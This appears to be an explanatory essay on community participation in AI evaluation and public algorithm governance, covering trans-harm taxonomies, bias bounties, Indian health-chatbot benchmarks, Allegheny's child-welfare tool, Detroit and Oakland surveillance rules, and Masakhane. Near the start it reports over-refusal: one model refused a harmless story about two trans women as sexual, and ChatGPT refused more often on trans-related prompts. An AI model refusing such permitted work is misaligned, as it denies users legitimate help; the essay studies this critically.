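- **Representational harms** include stereotypes and refusals that treat trans people as a taboo subject. One model refused to write a story about two trans women because it took the request to be sexual.
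- **Interpersonal harms** include unsafe medical advice and the use of someone's former name.
- **Quality-of-service harms** include nonsensical answers and failure to understand a slur that trans people have reclaimed.
- **Social system harms** include misinformation, such as an unfounded claim that trans women of colour live to 35 on average.
- **Allocative harms** include loss of access to jobs, housing or health care.

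The experts also voted on which behaviours developers should fix first, and prioritised contradicting hateful input, representing trans people from more varied backgrounds, preventing misinformation, and keeping political propaganda out of answers. This gave them some influence over what to measure, though Google's researchers combined the workshops' five taxonomies into one.

Some of these harms are invisible in a single conversation, so Ungless and colleagues recommend looking at many answers together. For example, one story with a thin trans character is unobjectionable, but a model that almost never writes about fat trans characters spreads a stereotype. In a small trial, they sent 972 creative-writing prompts to five models and used Google's Gemini Pro to judge the answers. Only ChatGPT refused significantly more often when a prompt mentioned transgender people. They present the trial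 as a demonstration, not a ranking, because Gemini Pro was also one of the five models tested and people checked only about 2% of its judgements.

Trans people's knowledge can be necessary to recognise harm. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (2025) examined two models' answers to questions about trans identity from the website Quora. The answers were often supportive, even when the questions were hostile, but others contained anti-trans content, often so subtle that only people who knew the community well could interpret it.

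It is harder to say who should define a good answer to a political question. The most common view in Google's survey was that a model should present both sides of topics such as access to bathrooms but endorse the pro-trans one. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* also recommends against neutrality that validates transphobia. Trans people have a strong claim to decide whether a story demeans them, and the statement about life expectancy is false whoever reads it. But other people will also want a say in how a chatbot used by millions answers questions about public policy. A developer could adopt the first two kinds of judgement from the taxonomy and consult more widely on the third.

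### Who owns the evaluation

In both the image study and the taxonomy, the researchers worked for AI developers, which could ignore the results. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) develops this objection by examining bias bounties, in which a company invites the public to find harmful behaviour in its system, usually for a prize, and scores the entries against its own rubric. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its photo-cropping algorithm. Some of Queer in AI's organisers took part and thought the rubric failed to capture common harms to queer people.

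They asked nine teams at the FAccT conference in 2022 to criticise and redesign such bounties. The teams' concerns included these:

- A company may have legal reasons not to find harm, and little commercial reason to help a small group.
- Participants have to expose themselves to abusive content and may out themselves by reporting it.
- Bounties favour people with technical skills.
- A bounty starts after deployment and looks for faults to fix, so participants cannot conclude that the company should withdraw the system.

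One team wrote that it did not want "random tech companies to have ownership of this".

Dennler and colleagues reply that communities should own the bounties. A queer organisation would then write the rubric, decide which harms were serious, and choose whether a bounty suited the system at all. One team suggested that youth centres could look after the data, while companies would provide tools but have no role in governance. Another proposal would let communities veto a system.

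Ownership would let a community write the rubric, but it would not by itself give the community access to a closed model or force a company to fix anything. A company could also block testers' accounts. On funding, Dennler and colleagues note that public grants and charities bring their own aims, and propose treating the work as mutual aid, sustained by its benefits to the community. Most of Queer in AI's organisers already lacked time for their volunteer work, so unpaid auditing could be hard to sustain, especially when developers release new models every few months.

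Support for community ownership in the workshop was also narrower than the conclusion suggests. Only two of the nine teams discussed who owned bounties and the owners' incentives, although five raised concerns about control. All the participants were attending an academic conference. As a compromise, companies could pay into a fund that an independent body distributes to community groups, with access to models guaranteed in advance. The groups could then publish harsh findings without losing their income.

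### Evaluations in India and Africa

The largest recent projects of this kind are in India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot called Samiksha, which tested how well chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India ran the pilot with Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work to people with few opportunities, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit.

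Five Indian health organisations influenced what the pilot measured by describing, in unpaid interviews, the questions people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 questions from their own experience, for 10 rupees per question. Examples included whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. The researchers wrote no reference answers because many questions had no single correct answer. Instead, 23 data workers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better answer in each pair.

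The data workers preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, to Sarvam-M, an Indian one, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Every judge ranked Llama-3.1 last. The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks, and their ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with people's (about 0.13). Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges cannot replace people in this setting, but could help sort large numbers of answers.

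A weak correlation does not show that the people were right. The data workers said they found accuracy hard to assess, which matters for medical advice because a clear and reassuring answer can be wrong. They were also all between 19 and 36 and regular chatbot users, and 14 of the 15 who wrote questions had been to university. They could only partly reflect the characteristics of the rural and low-income patients many health organisations serve. Ideally, patients would judge whether they could understand and follow an answer, and doctors would judge whether it was safe.

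The project has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations, according to Microsoft. Karya calls it one of the largest public "community-led" evaluations to date. "Co-designed" is more accurate, because the community supplied the questions and many of the judgements, but the three partner organisations started and designed the project. CCG Delhi's *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* argues more broadly that governments, companies and the global North still dominate multilingual evaluation. It warns that companies' voluntary commitments at the India AI Impact Summit could become a box-ticking exercise.

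African researchers are short of people as well as money. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes how benchmarks for less-resourced languages spread quickly while speakers had little part in designing them and a small pool of multilingual academics did much of the labelling. Masakhane, the African research network, responded by involving native speakers at every stage of building language tools. Its approach is closer to community leadership than Samiksha's, although researchers who speak a language may have different priorities from farmers who speak it.

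Most tests for stereotypes in AI models reflect Western social hierarchies, so a model could avoid every stereotype in WinoQueer and still repeat insults about a Nigerian ethnic group. *AfriStereo* (2025) addresses this gap with a dataset for testing models for African stereotypes. A Ugandan benchmark tests cultural knowledge, and AfriMed-QA drew on both medical experts and users for questions about health in Africa.

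### Results that change a model

It is hard to find a released model that its developer says was changed because of a community's evaluation. The closest example is probably *UPDESH* (2025), a project that created training data in 13 Indian languages. Its researchers used Samiksha's method to collect 4,399 questions in 11 languages, then used the questions to make 91,982 head-to-head comparisons between saved versions of their models. Such comparisons can help a developer choose which version to keep, but it is unclear whether these affected any product. Karya is also working with Anthropic to evaluate conversational AI for agriculture and law, but has not announced any resulting change to a model.

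Some experimental evidence suggests that training a model on a community's own words can change its results. Felkner and colleagues further trained models on either news about queer issues or tweets by queer people, and the tweets generally lowered WinoQueer bias scores more. These were laboratory experiments, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that users encounter fewer stereotypes.

Organisations that run their own chatbots can act on evaluation results more easily. Four of the five health organisations in the Samiksha pilot had already deployed one. If patients understood Qwen3's answers better and doctors found them safe, these organisations could switch to it without persuading a developer to change anything. Patients would still depend on the organisation to switch. A developer could give evaluators more power by agreeing before a test what result would delay a release, such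 as more than two unsafe answers per hundred, and by letting health workers and patients decide whether the model had passed.

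## When community input binds a public body

An Indian health organisation that runs its own chatbot can switch models if patients ask it to. When a county's child welfare office gives a parent a risk score, she cannot go to a different office, so she can influence the score only if officials choose to listen or someone else can make them.

### Participation-washing

Critics of participation-washing argue that organisations often consult people without letting them change anything. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguished three forms of participation. In participation as work, people label images or solve reCAPTCHA puzzles, often unpaid and unaware that they are helping to train a model. In participation as consultation, designers hold a workshop or two and then move on. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship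 that benefits both sides. The researchers warned that when cities make workshops a condition of planning approval, experts may treat them as a formality and ignore what people tell them.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues gave an older example in *Power to the People?* (2022). In the 1920s the British empire governed parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made colonial orders appear to have local support. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, wanted more participation in AI but warned against treating it as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

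Delgado and colleagues' survey of 80 AI projects suggests that consultation is the norm. As Pandey and Saxena summarise it, most projects used communities as informants or let other people stand in for them. That alone isn't participation-washing. For example, a hospital that asks patients about an app's layout doesn't mislead them if it tells them that everything else is settled.

### The legibility trap

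Pandey and Saxena try to explain why so many consultations change so little. They start from the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society into standard categories so that officials can administer it. An agency that must account for a consultation counts the meetings and sorts comments under headings it chose in advance. It can process a comment about data security, but it has no heading for a demand not to deploy the system. They call this the legibility trap and argue that it affects sincere officials as well as cynical ones.

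Suppose 40 people speak at a hearing on a fraud-detection algorithm. Twenty-five ask the city not to use it, 10 want it to drop certain variables, and 5 want clearer letters. Staff fill in a form with columns for "suggested improvement" and "action taken". They enter the 15 requests for changes, but not the 25 objections, and adopt 12. The city can then truthfully report that it adopted 80% of suggested improvements, although only 12 of the 40 speakers, or 30%, got what they asked for.

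Pandey and Saxena also think that some statements express more than preferences. Following the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they distinguish testimony, which an agency can log as a concern, from witnessing, in which someone describes an injustice that the system is part of. They argue that speaking for years without an answer gradually weakens people's ability to act politically, and they count this as a harm in itself. Their main evidence of this harm in these cases is one Detroit organiser's remark that she was "beyond exhausted".

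They tested the idea on 22 documents from three US cases. The table summarises the cases, using their account and Allegheny County's own documents.

| | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A score that helps staff decide which reports about children to investigate | Police facial recognition, linked to a camera network | Any surveillance technology the city wants to acquire |
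| Who took part | Funders, service providers, courts, advocates and consumer groups | Residents and civil rights groups | A commission of nine volunteers |
| What they said | They raised privacy and racial and economic disparities | Opponents wanted the city to stop using the technology | The commission makes recommendations and requests documents |
| What power they had | They could comment | They could comment; since 2021 the council must hold a hearing and vote before police deploy new technology | The council must consider the commission's advice before it approves anything |
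| What changed | The county left race out of the model, for several reasons, and went ahead | The council extended the contract in 2020 and passed an ordinance in 2021 | The city must justify new technology and report on it every year |

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County's child welfare hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool draws on government records, including child protection, public mental health and county jail records. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and usually shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the software selects an investigation by default, but a supervisor can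 override it. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as still in use.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the county consulted professionals and called them the community. They quote the county's statement that it held six project meetings, including three early ones for "key external stakeholders". They omit the next part of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), which describes three open meetings to which the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The consulting firm Hornby Zeller, whose evaluation appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), also lists "consumer groups" among those the meetings addressed. In social services, consumers are the people who use the services, so some parents may have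 been represented at the meetings. Scott Hollander, who ran an organisation that advocates for children in the system, told the Associated Press (2017) that many advisory and community groups had vetted the tool.

The consultation was therefore broader than Pandey and Saxena suggest, but their main criticism mostly holds. Neither document names or quotes a parent. The outsiders Hornby Zeller interviewed were service providers, advocates, funders and a family court judge. The judge admitted that she lacked the knowledge to examine the algorithm and supported the tool because she trusted the presenters. Another outsider said the county had given the same presentation for two years. At least some of these meetings seem to have done more to inform people than to consult them.

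Pandey and Saxena also say the meetings dealt with who owned the data. Hornby Zeller's evaluation records a more difficult discussion, about whether the tool would preserve or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. Administrators later left race out of the model, but it is unclear how much the meetings mattered, because administrators had also taken ethical and legal advice and the developers had found that including race did not significantly improve accuracy. Other variables, such as criminal justice history, are still correlated with race. The county's FAQ states that feedback influenced the project throughout but gives no example. The minutes could show whether the meetings had any effect. Beryl Lipton's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* shows that Lipton requested them under Pennsylvania's public records law and that the county released a large set of files, but it is unclear whether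 these included the minutes.

The county's strongest argument is that the tool helps staff make better decisions than they made without it. Before 2016, staff investigated 48% of the reports that the model later classified as lowest-risk and dismissed about a quarter of those it classified as highest-risk. Two ethicists commissioned by the county concluded that failing to use the most accurate predictor would itself raise ethical problems. They thought racial bias in the data was less troubling than in policing, because a high score leads to further inquiry and an offer of help instead of punishment.

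Many families would dispute that an investigation counts as help. The department's 2024 review describes seven discussion groups that academic researchers held with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants said that such tools made agencies seem more punitive, that the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say. The review responded that the concerns "did not appear justified", partly because the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps.

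This case fits the legibility trap poorly. Pandey and Saxena report that no official record they studied contains challenges to a system's premise, but the county published several such challenges and rejected them. The county's records may have filtered out objections before 2016, but by 2024 the obstacle was the parents' lack of power. No rule required the county to change anything, or even to put their case to an independent decision-maker.

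The evidence on racial gaps does favour the county. A 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers, which the review cites, found that the tool cut the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) used a different method in their evaluation for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. According to the department's comparison, they found a 32% reduction in the gap across all reports, while the developers' study found 46%.

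Critics cite a 2022 analysis by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity and that staff reduced it to 9%. This finding and the county's can both be right. The county's studies compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while Cheng's team compared the tool's scores with the decisions staff made when they could see those scores. Staff may do better with the tool than they did without it, and also better than the tool would alone.

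Parents and officials can still disagree about whether a narrower racial gap is an improvement. An earlier Stanford evaluation found that the gap in opened cases narrowed partly because the county opened more cases on white children. Better accuracy figures cannot resolve the disagreement, because officials see these cases as help for children who needed it, while a parent who regards the agency as a threat sees it reaching more families.

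The county has since consulted families more directly. For Hello Baby, a later programme for parents of newborns, it held feedback sessions with families who had used prevention services, especially fathers (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Community Engagement*, 2020). The department says it incorporated all the input, but the families do not appear to have had a vote.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

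Detroit's Project Green Light is a network of cameras at businesses that stream video to the police. In 2017 the police began using facial recognition with it, under a contract with DataWorks Plus. Pandey and Saxena say the city signed the contract without public input. Civil rights groups organised against the technology and spoke at several council hearings. On 29 September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. Councilmember James Tate argued that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

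According to Pandey and Saxena, the council turned Petty's account of racial injustice into a preference that it could weigh against others. Tate did answer a different point from the one Petty made. But although Petty's side lost a vote, her words and the demand to stop were public and remain on the record. One of the 22 documents is a radio station's report of them.

The council also had reason to weigh Petty's view against others. Crime victims are affected too, and some live in the same neighbourhoods as the people police wrongly suspect. Petty spoke from experience and for an organised coalition, while Tate had been elected. To decide between them, the council needed to answer Petty's argument that some uses of the technology are unjust however many residents want them. A majority vote does not settle that kind of claim, which is partly why courts and written rights exist.

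By Pandey and Saxena's own account, the coalition's campaign had a consequence, although they label the case "absorption without consequence". In 2021, the council responded to the campaign by passing an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology. The ordinance's weakness is its exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council approves extensions in closed session. Petty predicted that repeated extensions would leave the rule with little effect.

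Litigation has also changed police practice. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. The settlement restricted the technology more directly than public comment at the 2020 hearing had, but it came only after Williams had spent a night in jail.

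### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

After residents campaigned against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned surveillance hub at the city's port, Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. A later ordinance, amended in 2021, requires the city to get the city council's approval before acquiring any surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights and civil liberties are protected.

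Pandey and Saxena identify four features that let Oakland partly escape the trap:

- The law gives the council the power to refuse before any particular proposal appears.
- The reviewing body is independent of the police.
- The city has to justify the technology, so residents do not have to prove it harmful.
- Departments must report every year on the technology they use.

Because of these features, Oakland officials would break the law if they made a purchase without the commission's review, whereas Allegheny County could have skipped a meeting and still launched its tool.

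However, the commission can only advise the elected councillors, who make the decision, so it has less power on Arnstein's ladder than a neighbourhood board with a veto. It is independent of the police but not of the city, which created it and can rewrite its powers. Pandey and Saxena establish a difference in legal duties by comparing the wording of the Oakland ordinance with that of Allegheny's FAQ. They do not identify a technology that the council rejected or that the police withdrew because they expected a refusal. Such a case would be better evidence that the duties affect decisions.

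The commission has also struggled to enforce the rules. In 2021 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued, arguing that Oakland's police and City Attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not giving the commission documents it had requested. The outcome of the suit is unclear. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to chase departments for information.

Pandey and Saxena report that Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for exigent circumstances, although their detailed description and Petty's criticism concern Detroit's. Some exception makes sense, because police who need to borrow a drone with a heat-sensing camera to find a gunman cannot wait for the next commission meeting. But if police could declare gun crime a permanent emergency, they could keep the drone for years. An ordinance can prevent this by defining an emergency narrowly, ending the permission after a few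 days, and requiring a public report and a normal vote before police use the drone again.

Pandey and Saxena accept that their argument would fail if co-design had made even one deployed public system accountable to a community without any outside legal authority. They found no such system in the research they reviewed. Amsterdam's Smart Check comes close, but the claimants who influenced its variables had no power to stop it. Three American cases are still a small basis for a general theory, and all involved organised opponents or published documents. Places without either could do worse, or could have quieter successes that nobody has studied.

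### A ledger for community input

If agencies lose track of what people tell them, better records might help. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a machine-readable record that connects each contribution to any change it caused. Suppose a city uses an image generator to help residents discuss plans for a waterfront. The ledger would work like this:

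1. A resident notices that the pictures leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator records the comment, how the city may use it, and what the resident will be paid.
2. The developers change the generator's instructions and link the change to the comment.
3. They turn the comment into a test, with fixed prompts and a scoring guide that participants have defined.
4. The city runs the test on every new version.
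5. If a version fails, an authorised community steward can issue a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault.
6. The people who contributed the test earn "participation credits", which the city can convert into payment under terms agreed in advance.

The test is the most useful part of the design because it runs before every release. It might stop a supplier from reintroducing a fault in 2028, which a workshop report from 2026 will not do. The credits also reflect the value that residents' work keeps after the workshop ends.

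Mushkani checked the documents of four urban AI projects, several of which he had worked on, to see how much of this information they already contained. Only one stated what it paid participants. None gave full details of consent or fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. The ledger is not yet in live use, and he tested only whether its data format could hold representative entries.

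One objection, suggested by Pandey and Saxena's argument, is that a more detailed record would filter people's words in more detail. A mother in Allegheny might ask the county not to score families at all. The ledger could store her request, but it is built to link comments to changes and tests, and her request leads to neither. Developers could turn part of it into a test, such as checking that a family's score does not rise just because the family receives food assistance. They could then report that the tool had passed, although she had objected to the scoring itself.

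A voucher comes closer to what she wants, because a steward could use one to pause the whole tool. But an agency decides whether to adopt vouchers, and they work only within systems it controls. They also apply to a capability that already exists, which is too late to prevent a purchase. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is "not a legal instrument", that organisations might fill in its fields without giving up any power, and that developers might link only the comments that suit them.

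These problems justify changing the ledger, but not abandoning records. The ledger could have a separate entry, open before procurement begins, for requests not to deploy a system, and officials could be required to answer each request in public. Pandey and Saxena themselves want agencies to publish such demands. The city could also keep full recordings with its summaries so that others could check what the summaries left out. Every record leaves something out, but some leave out much less than others, and without any record it would be hard to show a court that a city had broken its promises.

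Good records can also put the people in them at risk. The mother might not want her criticism in the permanent files of an agency that can investigate her. The ledger allows pseudonyms and lets a community organisation hold contributors' names, which would protect her better than a sign-in sheet at the county's office.

### Which powers count

A veto is the most direct power, but giving parents alone a veto over Allegheny's tool would leave out the children it is meant to protect, whose interests may conflict with their parents'. A veto in 2016 might also have preserved the larger racial gaps of the old process. One option is a board that includes parents, people who were in care as children, and child protection staff. The county could overrule the board only through a public vote of elected members, with written reasons. This board would have more power than Oakland's commission, and voters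 could still remove whoever made the final decision.

Control of an agency's budget can work as a veto over the systems it buys, unless the money comes from elsewhere. The Richard King Mellon Foundation supported Allegheny's search for a developer, and other foundations paid for the tool's evaluations. A rule that applies only to public spending would not cover such gifts.

Developing and evaluating the first version of the tool cost $1,185,424, excluding running costs. That is about $100 for each of the 11,751 reports in 2017 in the category the tool covers. The parents preferred direct payments, but a single payment of $100 would not transform a family's life. A community body probably needs its own budget more than it needs control of the agency's. Allegheny's two evaluations cost $405,424, and a fraction of that could have paid an analyst who worked for families.

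Procurement conditions are easier to win because an agency has to write a contract anyway. A city could require the supplier to pass the community's tests before each release, give the oversight commission the documents it requests, and accept termination without a penalty if the council withdraws approval. Residents need a say before the city invites bids. Allegheny's 2014 invitation already asked for predictive analytics, so people who joined later were discussing a tool that the county had decided to look for. The city and the supplier sign the contract, so if both ignore a condition, residents may be unable to enforce it unless the contract or a law gives them that right.

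A right to sue closes this gap only where officials have a legal duty. Allegheny's invited groups could hardly have sued over advice that the county was free to ignore, and Māori face a similar limit where no statute gives the Treaty legal force. Secure Justice could sue because Oakland's ordinance created duties. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, however, and a group with no lawyer may be unable to use this right. An ordinance can make the right more practical by letting any resident bring a case, making the city pay the legal costs of residents who win, and suspending use of the technology until officials comply.

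## What happens when participation is scaled up

Oakland's commission reviews technology for one city, and residents can attend the council meeting that decides whether to buy it. A single foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, may draft medical notes in Kenya and mark homework in Britain, and its developer may replace it within months. Participation depends on people having time to understand a system, trust in whoever runs the process, and knowledge of the place where the system operates, none of which is easy to scale up. Delgado and colleagues note that methods for involving people in one narrow choice, such as how to measure a model's performance, may not carry over to decisions about what data to collect or what a large language model is for.

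### Three tensions between communities and companies

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, compared the way community-based participation works with the way commercial AI works. They found three tensions:

- **Central or distributed development.** A company usually builds one system and sells it everywhere, while community projects spread the work among local groups, which may want different systems.
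- **Calculated or self-identified publics.** A company may work out from data who its public is, for example by drawing a sample that matches a country's ages and incomes. In community projects, people decide for themselves that a system affects them and come forward.
- **Instrumental or intrinsic value.** A company tends to want public input because it improves the product. Community groups also value having a say for its own sake.

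The researchers think that these tensions depend on circumstances and that people can resolve them. Commercial AI operates worldwide because investors paid for data centres, software and staff. Participation has had no comparable investment. The researchers use case studies to show that it can grow when someone pays for the infrastructure. In Choksi and colleagues' summary of the proposal, this infrastructure would include ways for communities to designate their own representatives.

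Case studies of successful investment show that growth is possible, but not how often it succeeds or what it would cost for a model with a billion users. Money also seems more likely to ease the first two tensions than the third, because a company that values input only for improving its product has a reason to stop paying once the improvements stop.

### The hours behind one model release

An invented example gives an idea of the work involved. A developer asks 50 communities to review every new version of its model. In each community, 16 people meet for 90 minutes, which was the size and length of Queer in AI's audit at EurIPS:

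50 communities × 16 people × 1.5 hours = 1,200 hours

This is a week's full-time work for 30 people. At $25 an hour, the participants would earn $30,000 in total. Recruiting 800 people, translating the material and analysing what they said could easily cost the developer more than the sessions, though a large company could still afford it.

Participants' time is scarcer. If ten developers each released four models a year and approached the same communities, each participant would give up 60 hours a year, and all participants together would give up 48,000.

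The developer then has to fit the answers into one model. If 50 communities each asked for five changes, there would be 250 requests, and some would conflict. One community might want a chatbot to answer teenagers' questions about contraception, while another might want it to tell them to ask their parents. The developer would choose between them, and each community would get a smaller share of its attention as more were added.

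### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected people can shape a model meant for almost any purpose. They reviewed ways developers had sought outside input, such as paying people to compare pairs of answers, polling the public on rules for a chatbot, and recruiting experts to look for faults. Most gave participants little power because the developer decided what to do with the results.

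The first reason they give is that companies control most of the leading models and have little incentive to share that control, especially when they deny liability for what customers do with the models. The second is that people discussing a general-purpose model have to talk in abstractions. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but less about whether a model should put respect above clarity.

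Suresh and colleagues would therefore move much of the participation away from the general model, which they call the "foundation". Above it they propose a "subfloor" of shared data, adapted models, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own the subfloor. The top layer, the "surface", is a particular tool in a particular place.

One of their examples is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Imagine that a pregnant Black patient says "my head been hurting". In African American Language, a stressed "been" means that the pain started long ago. The software might record a headache but leave out how long she has had it, although a persistent headache in pregnancy can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure. The layers could deal with this as follows:

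1. In the subfloor, patient organisations record the speech of the communities they serve. One in a mostly Black area collects African American Language, and Black midwives advise on which mistakes would be dangerous. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants collects other accents and idioms, and names mental health as a main concern.
2. The organisations pool these recordings to adapt a shared speech recogniser, and turn the dangerous mistakes into tests.
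3. At the surface, patients and staff at one hospital look at the test results and decide whether they want the software at all.
4. If they do, they add tests for their own patients, such as speakers of Haitian Creole. They also make sure that patients can opt out and that someone checks each note before it enters the record.

This division could save a lot of work. If 100 hospitals each carried out the 1,200-hour review from the invented example, they would need 120,000 hours. If the patient organisations did it once and each hospital held a single 90-minute meeting of 16 people, the total would be 3,600 hours:

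1,200 + (100 × 16 × 1.5) = 3,600

Suresh and colleagues discussed each of their examples with an expert in the field, but the examples are hypothetical. A related project suggests the middle layer would be hard to build. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports that researchers who co-designed a language model for journalists to control ran into conflicts between one-size-fits-all models and the way journalists work.

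It is also unclear who would be responsible if the note left out the patient's long headache, since the model's developer, the patient organisations and the hospital could each blame the others. A subfloor with a very wide remit, such as the whole English language, might become another distant central body. The patient organisations would also still depend on the foundation. If the company changed its model, they would have to run their tests again, unless they had chosen a model they could download and keep.

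### Three ways to grow

Organisers can scale up participation by adding people to one process, linking many local groups, or turning a community's judgements into criteria that software applies.

Adding people is the most familiar way to scale up participation. The AI company Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the principles with the most support. The company left out divisive questions, such as whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held forums with thousands of participants around the world. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, calls the scale of such forums admirable but says they often produce abstract advice. She also warns that people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of the people most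 affected by a system.

Arithmetic supports her warning. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about five members in a sample of 1,000. If all five objected to a principle that everyone else supported, the principle would still have 99.5% agreement. A large process also has little time for each person. If 1,000 people each spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 50 hours.

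A network of local groups keeps more of the detail, because each group can work in its own language on problems its members recognise. It is less uniform, since the groups may ask different questions and get results that are hard to compare. Places with no organised group may be left out altogether. A network also needs a body to raise money and coordinate, and that body can gain power over the groups it serves, which is also a risk in networks of small cooperatives.

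Automatic criteria are the easiest way to scale up participation. Once a community has written a rubric, a model can apply it to a million pictures overnight. Johnson and colleagues separate the debate about what to measure from building the measuring tool, so the community doesn't need technical training. But the model's mistakes also multiply. Their automated judge agreed with the researcher 84% of the time on guide canes, and at that rate it would disagree on 160,000 pictures in a million.

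Automation also gives a few people's opinions a very wide reach. Johnson and colleagues treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their disability or home state. If developers adopted the rubric as a standard, ten blind and partially sighted people in Britain would in effect have set it for developers worldwide. The rubric also leaves out any objection that nobody thought of in the workshop, and it can't be used to decide whether anyone should build the image generator.

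### Masakhane's growth from volunteers to grants

The African network Masakhane is a well-documented case of this kind of growth. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning gathering, as an online effort to build translation software. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper, listed a symbol for the whole community first, followed by the named authors in random order.

Africa has more than 2,100 living languages, but in 2018 only 5 of 2,695 affiliations at the five major language technology conferences were with African institutions. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how Masakhane recruited people to work on machine translation for African languages. Anyone could join without qualifications. Members held weekly video meetings, voted on the agendas and shared the notes, so nobody had to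 attend every time. Tutorials showed beginners how to train a translation model on Google's online computing service, and researchers from other continents acted as mentors. Someone who joined to translate school materials could go on to build the translation software.

Within a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 46 translation benchmarks, including benchmarks from English into 39 African languages. The 33 people who contributed benchmarks chose the languages they valued most, 16 of which had almost no digital data. Members also started collecting data themselves. A Namibian participant, for example, held sessions with Damara speakers to record and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

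Speakers found problems that did not show up in the usual scores. Most of the models had been trained on religious texts translated for missionary work, and they scored well on similar texts. Eleven volunteers then spent up to ten days correcting 707 machine translations, in nine languages, of text from talks and a survey about COVID-19. The table compares the results for seven languages using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation.

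| Language | Training examples | Score on religious text | Score on COVID-19 survey, after correction by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Hausa (first evaluator) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 |

The volunteers edited the machine's output, which normally raises the score because editors keep whatever is acceptable. Scores still fell for Dendi, Pidgin and Igbo, which is a bad sign. Igbo has many dialects, and the evaluator had to choose one, which the model did not follow consistently. Most languages seem to have had only one evaluator, so Yoruba's high score may partly reflect a lenient evaluator.

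Nekoto and colleagues judged the experiment by the number and variety of its participants, languages and publications. It succeeded by that standard, but they did not compare it with a conventional project. Participation was also uneven. Only about 8% of the 400 participants contributed a benchmark, and fewer than 3% evaluated translations.

Since then, large donors have become interested in the work that Masakhane's volunteers began. In February 2025, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reported that the Gates Foundation and government donors from Germany, Britain and Canada were discussing a role for Masakhane as a hub for African research. A Gates official estimated that including about 40 languages would cost $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million each. At that price, all of Africa's languages would cost about $2.7 billion, so someone has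 to decide which ones to include first.

Much of that choice is now made through the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which is based at the nonprofit Masakhane Research Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 to the nonprofit over 40 months. In January 2026 the Hub called for proposals to build datasets in 50 languages, with support from the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm, and British and Canadian public bodies, according to TechAfrica News (2026).

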